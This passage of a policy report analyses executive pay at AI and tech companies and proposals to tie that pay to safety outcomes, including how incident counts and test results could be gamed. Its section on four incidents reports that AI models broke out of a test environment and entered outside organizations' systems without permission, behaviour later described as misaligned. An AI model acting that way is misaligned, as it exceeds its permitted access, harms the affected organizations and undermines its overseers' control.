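Nadella's total pay fell by about 6% to $90.6 million in fiscal 2026, according to the October 2026 proxy statement (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*). Shareholders are due to vote on the package on December 8. If the board kept the 2025 terms, Nadella could have earned at most $1.5 million from the security measure, or 1.7% of his total pay.

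The cash bonus reportedly shrank because revenue from Xbox content fell 5%. In the 2025 plan, Xbox revenue affected the long-term award but was not a separate measure in the bonus. Either the board changed the bonus for 2026 or the press confused the bonus with the long-term award. In both cases, weak video game sales visibly reduced the chief executive's pay.

### Anthropic's pay and its conditions

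Until recently, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, disclosed less about executive pay than Microsoft. Some were private and didn't have to file proxy statements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose its executives' pay when it applied to sell shares to the public in 2026.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earned $18 million for 2025, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, earned $16.4 million. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, took these figures from a Reuters report on the company's prospectus, which describes it to potential investors. Most of this pay was in shares and options. In July the company doubled each sibling's salary to $1.4 million.

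The board has also promised both of them restricted stock units, which turn into shares once the executive meets certain conditions. Some units depend on staying with the company, and others are tied to the stock market listing. As Stanciuc describes them, neither condition concerns safety.

Tying pay to a listing could make executives less willing to do anything that might delay it, such as holding back a profitable model. Senators raised a similar objection when Boeing tied part of its chief executive's award to the return of the 737 MAX, but Boeing's condition at least required the return to be safe. The new units may add little to the Amodeis' incentive, though, because their shares in the company already gave them a strong reason to want a successful listing.

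Those existing shares make annual pay a weak incentive, and a safety bonus of a few million dollars would be tiny by comparison. Anthropic's valuation could exceed $2 trillion. The prospectus, as Reuters described it, did not give the founders' stakes, but at $2 trillion a 1% stake would be worth $20 billion. A 1% change in the share price would change the stake's value by $200 million, or 11 times Dario Amodei's pay for 2025. Courtney Yu of Equilar, a firm that collects pay data, told Reuters that founders rarely need large annual pay because they can live off the shares they own.

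The seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. In the example, the founder would keep $4 billion, so a 1% change in the share price would be worth $40 million instead of $200 million. The pledge reduces how much the founders personally gain from fast growth, which no bonus plan described so far does. But they would give away the same 80% whether or not the company's models caused harm, and a founder who cares about the charities still has a reason to want a high share price.

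### Who could change the founders' pay

At BP, a shareholder revolt in 2016 led to lower pay for the chief executive the following year. Anthropic's outside shareholders will have much less influence. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organized by the seven founders will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. The founders could therefore outvote every other shareholder in an advisory vote on executive pay.

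However, a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally chooses and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors, so the founders' share does not elect most of the board. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company and to include experts in AI safety and national security. Microsoft's outside directors, by contrast, receive $250,000 of their basic $375,000 annual pay in Microsoft shares, so they gain when the share price rises.

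Directors chosen by the Trust could insist on a safety measure in executive pay, because the board sets pay. They would also have legal grounds to do so, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people the company affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI.

Whether they would insist is less certain. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Anthropic will also count as a "controlled company" on Nasdaq. Nasdaq exempts such companies from its rule that only independent directors may set executives' pay, though they can still choose to follow it.

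### Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI

Annual pay can also be a poor guide to what an executive stands to gain at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, received $10.9 million for 2025, most of which paid for his personal security. The SEC also requires a measure called "compensation actually paid", which, despite its name, includes changes in the value of shares the executive has not yet received. By that measure, Pichai's figure was $213.9 million, according to Stanciuc.

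| Executive | Company | Period | Reported pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Year to June 2026 | $90.6 million |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 2025 | $18.0 million |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic | 2025 | $16.4 million |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet | 2025 | $10.9 million |

Pichai's two figures differ by roughly $200 million, largely because of the value of his unvested shares. Gains of that size could outweigh a safety measure that affected only his annual cash bonus. To have much effect, the measure would need to apply to the shares, as BP's three-year safety condition did.

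Founders hold most of the votes at several other AI developers: Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI. Zuckerberg has taken a salary of $1 for years, so Meta has no meaningful salary or bonus of his to reduce if its AI causes harm. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no shares in the company. An executive in that position may care more about influence or reputation than about money, and a pay plan has little effect on either.

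Even a complete set of filings would leave out much of the relevant information. American disclosure rules cover only a few top executives, five at Microsoft. The person who decides whether a new model is ready for release may be a research director whose bonus terms never become public. That director could earn more for careful testing or for meeting a launch date, and outsiders would not know which. A pay committee can also consider safety when it judges "culture" or "leadership" without listing it as a measure. So if a company discloses no safety measure, its executives' pay may still depend partly on safety, but shareholders cannot check how much.

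## Proposals to tie AI executives' pay to safety outcomes

Few people have proposed tying AI executives' pay to safety. The clearest academic proposal takes up a few paragraphs of an article, a shareholder resolution at Meta proposed only a study, and most other suggestions concern the staff who test models. Most companies that mention AI in their bonus plans reward adoption and new capabilities, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI in Incentive Plans*.

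### Performance shares that depend on AI safety

The academic proposal comes from *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. It starts from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman and reinstated him days later, after employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. The chapter's admittedly speculative explanation is that OpenAI had shielded its board from shareholders but had given a stake in its profits to Microsoft and the employees, whom it could not do without. In February 2024, employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

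The chapter therefore suggests replacing the shares that executives and employees receive with performance shares, which typically pay out after three years. Recipients would get more shares if the company met its AI safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it did not. The chapter does not say what the goals should be or how many shares should depend on them.

The chapter raises two problems with its own proposal. First, safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it has great influence over everyone's pay, and a board that has drifted toward profit could abuse that influence. The chapter suggests giving the job to an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Second, some dangers may appear long after the three years are over, and recruits would not accept a much longer wait.

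### Meta's vote on child safety and pay

In May 2026 Meta's shareholders voted on whether its compensation committee should study linking senior executives' pay to child safety. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) argues for the resolution. Most of it concerns social media, but it also accuses Meta of loosening the safeguards on its AI chatbots to attract more traffic. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that the chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with reporters who said they were minors.

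Meta's board answered that its pay program already supported the company's priorities and that the committee was best placed to design it. Proxy Impact replied that the program had no measurable condition on child safety and that the resolution left the design to that committee.

The sponsors suggested in a press release (PR Newswire, 2026) that Meta could use its data on harassment reports, time spent on its apps and removals of underage accounts. These numbers are hard to interpret. Removals rise when Meta enforces its age limit better, but also when more children sign up. Harassment reports fall if reporting becomes harder, so a bonus for fewer reports would give executives no reason to make reporting easier. The European Commission had provisionally found that users needed up to seven clicks to reach Meta's reporting tools.

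Only 3.4% of votes supported the resolution. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, but the resolution would have failed even without his shares, according to a recalculation in *Meta AGM Results*. Railpen, which manages British railway pensions, attributes the failure of similar resolutions largely to concentrated voting power like his.

| 2026 resolution at Meta | Votes in favor | Without Zuckerberg's shares |
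|---|---|---|
| Study linking executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Hold a shareholder vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | 87.3% |

Earlier child safety resolutions at Meta won up to 59% of the independent vote, according to the sponsors. Many investors apparently wanted Meta to do more for children and wanted more say on executive pay, but did not want to tie pay to child safety.

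### Cash for the people who judge the risks

In 2024 Adam Scholl proposed that AI companies use cash, not shares, to pay the people who evaluate a model's risks. Nearly all staff at these companies receive much of their pay in shares, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing new models. An evaluator who warns against a release therefore risks losing a lot of money.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, concluded that AI companies should pay risk evaluators in cash rather than shares. The best objection he knew of was that if evaluators own shares, a warning costs them money, so colleagues have more reason to believe it. Colleagues may also be more loyal to evaluators whom the company pays like everyone else. A critic replied that a company should act on the estimated risk, ideally under rules fixed in advance, and not on how much the evaluator sacrificed. Greenblatt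 agreed in principle but doubted that AI companies work that way.

That conclusion seems right. A warning that costs the evaluator money is persuasive only if the evaluator gives it, and the potential loss may also lead the evaluator to stay silent or underestimate the risk. The change would also be affordable. One participant in the discussion put a mid-level engineer's pay at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. On those figures, replacing 50 evaluators' shares with cash would cost less than $30 million a year.

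*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) cites Scholl and suggests paying testers partly for the flaws they find and giving them no stock options in the developer. These proposals would not change the chief executive's pay, but they would make the evidence behind a safety bonus more reliable.

### Codes and bills

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, a document stating which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) would grade companies partly on whether the people carrying out the framework have an incentive to follow it, such as rewards for compliance and "financial consequences" for failures. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, commits its signatories to a healthy risk culture. ASIS International, an association of security professionals,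 reports that the code's examples include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Such incentives could include bonuses, but the code leaves companies a lot of choice.

American legislators have focused on companies. Representative Ro Khanna's September 2026 plan called for certification of new models and for liability and criminal penalties for companies, according to Semafor. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $20 million a day, according to a report published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Such a fine would reduce an executive's bonus only if the bonus formula counted it, and BP's "underlying" profit shows how a formula can exclude such costs.

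Investors have mostly asked for oversight too. SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that represents investors, asked Alphabet to make its audit committee responsible for overseeing AI risks but did not ask for any change in pay.

### Five measures a board could use

Reportable incidents are the closest equivalent to an injury rate. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, who suggested judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, by whether they are on time and avoid crashes. The company would do most of the counting, because it holds the records of what its models did. An executive could lower the count by searching those records less thoroughly or by classifying an event as too minor to report.

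Safety tests provide far more data, since a company can run thousands of trials on each model. The company's own staff would run most of the tests, and outside evaluators or government institutes would repeat some. An executive could improve the results by choosing easier tests or by having staff train the model on cases similar to the test, though this training may not change how the model behaves elsewhere. If testers earn more for finding flaws while the executive earns more when they find few, the executive also has a reason to hire fewer testers.

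A board could also score executives on the share of commitments the company kept under its safety framework. Anthropic has proposed industry rules that would require each company to name an officer responsible for its framework. That officer could keep the score, and an outside auditor could check it. The easiest way to improve the score is to weaken the commitments. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* criticized a version of Anthropic's own policy that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without adequate protection. Such a clause may be justified, but a company that uses it could still report that it kept every commitment. To prevent this, the board could score executives against the framework in force at the start of the year.

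Executives have less control over outside auditors' findings. But a low number of findings may only mean that the company chose a lenient auditor or showed it very little. A better measure is the share of serious findings that the company fixes on time, as confirmed by the auditor. The auditor's access matters just as much. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, including offices, badges and company laptops.

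Executive pay could also depend on the share of staff concerns that the company resolves. A board committee could track these concerns through a confidential channel that bypasses the executives. Managers could inflate the share by closing cases without fixing anything, or by discouraging employees from reporting difficult ones. The committee could limit this by reading a sample of closed cases and asking the employees who reported them whether the company had dealt with the problem.

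Of the five, serious audit findings fixed on time looks the most promising, provided that the executives do not choose the auditor.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations without permission. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a mistake in a contractor's test environment had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing its own records and urged other developers to do the same.

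In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents.

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive had a target safety bonus of $500,000. The bonus would pay $1 million if the company recorded no incidents that year, $500,000 for two, $250,000 for three, and nothing for four or more.

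| What the company searches for and counts | Incidents | Safety payment |
|---|---|---|
| It never reviews the transcripts | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| It counts the three cases from July | 3 | $250,000 |
| It adds the case that the first search missed | 4 | $0 |
| It counts only July's cases, and excludes mistakes by contractors | 0 | $1,000,000 |

The first row assumes that none of the organizations traced the intrusion back to Anthropic. In that case, the review and the wider search would have cost the executive $1 million, even though the models had done the same things either way. A board should want that review and search after hearing about a competitor's accident.

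An executive's safety score can also depend on the cause the company gives for an incident. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that the company's September explanation contradicted the one from July. The September explanation described the models' behavior as misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the developer intended. If a bonus counted only misaligned behavior, an executive would have had a reason to blame only the contractor's mistake.

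A board could instead exclude incidents that the company finds and reports itself, and count only those that outsiders find first. None of the four cases would then have reduced the executive's pay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of a Claude model. That fifth incident might have counted, but because the institute ran the test, Anthropic had little chance to find the problem first.

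If self-reported incidents don't count against executives' pay, executives lose that reason to hide them but also have less reason to prevent them. The board would also need to measure precaution, for example by tracking the share of risky tests in which someone confirmed beforehand that the model had no internet connection. That check addresses the mistake behind these four incidents, but not how the models behaved once they were online.

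### The model OpenAI held back

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The effect of such a decision on OpenAI executives' pay is not public, so this example uses invented figures. An executive has a target bonus of $2 million and owns $100 million of the company's shares. Releasing the model would raise the payout on growth from 90% to 110% of target and the share price by 1%. No accident happens that year, whether or not the model is released.

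| Pay plan | Bonus if released | Bonus if held back | Executive's gain from releasing, including shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only | $2.2 million | $1.8 million | $1.4 million |
| 80% growth, 20% few incidents | $2.16 million | $1.84 million | $1.32 million |
| Growth, with a gate for releasing a model that failed its tests | $0 | $1.8 million | –$0.8 million |

Under growth-based pay, holding back counts as poor performance. The 20% safety weight hardly changes this, because the safety portion pays out in full as long as nothing goes wrong that year. Only the gate makes holding back the better choice for the executive, and only if the executive owns no more than $180 million of shares. Above that, a 1% rise in the share price is worth more than the $1.8 million bonus.

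Growth-based pay does not always favor release, though. If the release carried a 5% chance of an accident that would cut the share price by 20%, the expected loss would cancel the 1% gain. An executive who expected to release a better model within weeks would also lose less by waiting.

OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to Huamani and Chan. An executive with an award tied to a listing, like the Amodeis', would have had to wait longer for those shares.

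The gate has weaknesses too. An executive could lower the pass mark or rerun the tests until the model passed. If the gate covered only public releases, the company could still use the model internally. Anthropic's four incidents happened during testing, so a gate on releases would not have covered them. A stricter gate would also cover internal use and require approval from evaluators who own no shares, as Scholl proposed.

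### Objections specific to AI companies

Many founders of AI companies own so many shares that no bonus could influence them much. A board can attach safety conditions to new shares, as the Harvard chapter proposes, but it cannot add them to shares that founders already own without the founders' consent. Boards have more influence over hired executives and research directors.

OpenAI formerly capped the returns of investors and employees (Weiss, 2026). According to the Harvard chapter, the limit for investors was up to 100 times their investment. A cap reduces the reward for taking extreme risks without anyone having to measure safety. But a cap that high leaves plenty of reason to grow, and OpenAI argued that capped profits could not attract the enormous sums it needed.

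Another objection is that there may be nothing left to claw back after the worst outcomes. Lawfare lists new biological weapons and the sabotage of power grids among the possible harms. The 2024 grading rubric defines a catastrophe as at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage. An executive who had to return $100 million would cover 0.1% of that damage. The company might also fail, and a clawback would then add little to the executive's loss because the shares would already be worthless.

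This objection is convincing against penalties that apply only after a disaster. It is weaker against pay that depends on precautions, or a gate that applies before a release, because the executive loses the money while the disaster can still be avoided. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also argues that managers' incentives probably favor short-term revenue over long-term safety, but it considers insurance as the remedy instead of bonuses. If the law required developers to insure against catastrophes, insurers would demand minimum precautions in advance, although the paper warns that the results depend heavily on liability law.

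Founders may also control the board that sets their pay, and outside shareholders can do little about it. At Alphabet, 98% of outside shareholders' votes in 2025 supported giving every share an equal vote, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, yet the founders kept control. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose work Governance Intelligence summarizes, argue that at OpenAI and Anthropic, "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up for safety, and investors do not have the final say. Such guardians could impose a safety condition on pay that profit-minded shareholders would reject. But OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 and still had to take him back, so guardians may not be able to enforce a condition that most employees oppose.

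A regulator could require AI developers to tie executive pay to safety, as California's utility regulator did with PG&E. However, PG&E needed the state's approval to leave bankruptcy, and most AI developers do not depend on a regulator in that way.

The lack of agreed measures may be the hardest objection to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework and found that the measurement methods, thresholds and institutions that would assess companies were much less developed than other parts of the plan, and that most of what the system needed did not yet exist. A board that ties large sums to a poor measure could do harm, as the injury rates at BP and Massey suggest.

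An AI developer could avoid having to measure safety by calculating bonuses as if it had spent a target amount on safety work, so executives could not raise their bonuses by cutting the safety budget. *Big Tech, Big Pay* (Herr, Qiu and Oden, 2026) describes a semiconductor equipment company that does this for research spending. If an AI developer planned to spend $500 million on safety work and executives cut this to $300 million, profit would rise by $200 million, but the bonus formula would still deduct $500 million, so the bonus would stay the same. Executives could get around the rule by labeling other costs as safety work, and the rule would not show whether the money was well spent. Still, it would remove one reward for neglecting safety, and accountants could check it.

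### What auditors, board reviews and incident laws could supply

Some of the missing evidence may soon exist. In September 2026, leaders of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). It calls for internal controls, a dedicated team to manage them, an outside auditor to verify them, and an independent board committee to review the auditor's reports and oversee fixes. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December.

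| Deadline | Promise by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible use in executive pay |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Keep records of incidents and overdue work |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Confirm that the company has fixed serious findings |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Provide dates to score progress against |
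| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Define what would trigger a gate |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance | Advise the compensation committee before it decides bonuses |

The last column is a suggestion, since none of the five promises mentions pay. The promises also set no deadline for finishing the audits, so the findings may come too late for 2026 bonuses. The compensation committees could use the findings for 2027 bonuses if they set the measures early in the year. The committees would have no earlier audits for comparison, so a target for fixing serious findings on time would make more sense than one for reducing the number of serious findings.

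Incident-reporting laws could give boards a definition of a safety incident that is harder to manipulate. As The Paypers reported in November 2026, California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 1, 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. A board that used a legal definition could not quietly narrow it after a bad year, although the company's lawyers would still judge whether an event met it. Critical incidents will probably be too rare for a board to learn much from a yearly count. It could learn more from how quickly the company discovered each incident and whether the company reported it on time.

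Federal law could go further. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a proposed bill, has its own definition of a critical safety incident. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would require any company that trains a sufficiently large model to report incidents, and companies above certain levels of revenue and spending to undergo yearly independent audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that an earlier bill would have had the government license the auditors and made developers report any hazard they found. Licensing would make it harder for executives to find a lenient auditor, which the White House accord does little to prevent.
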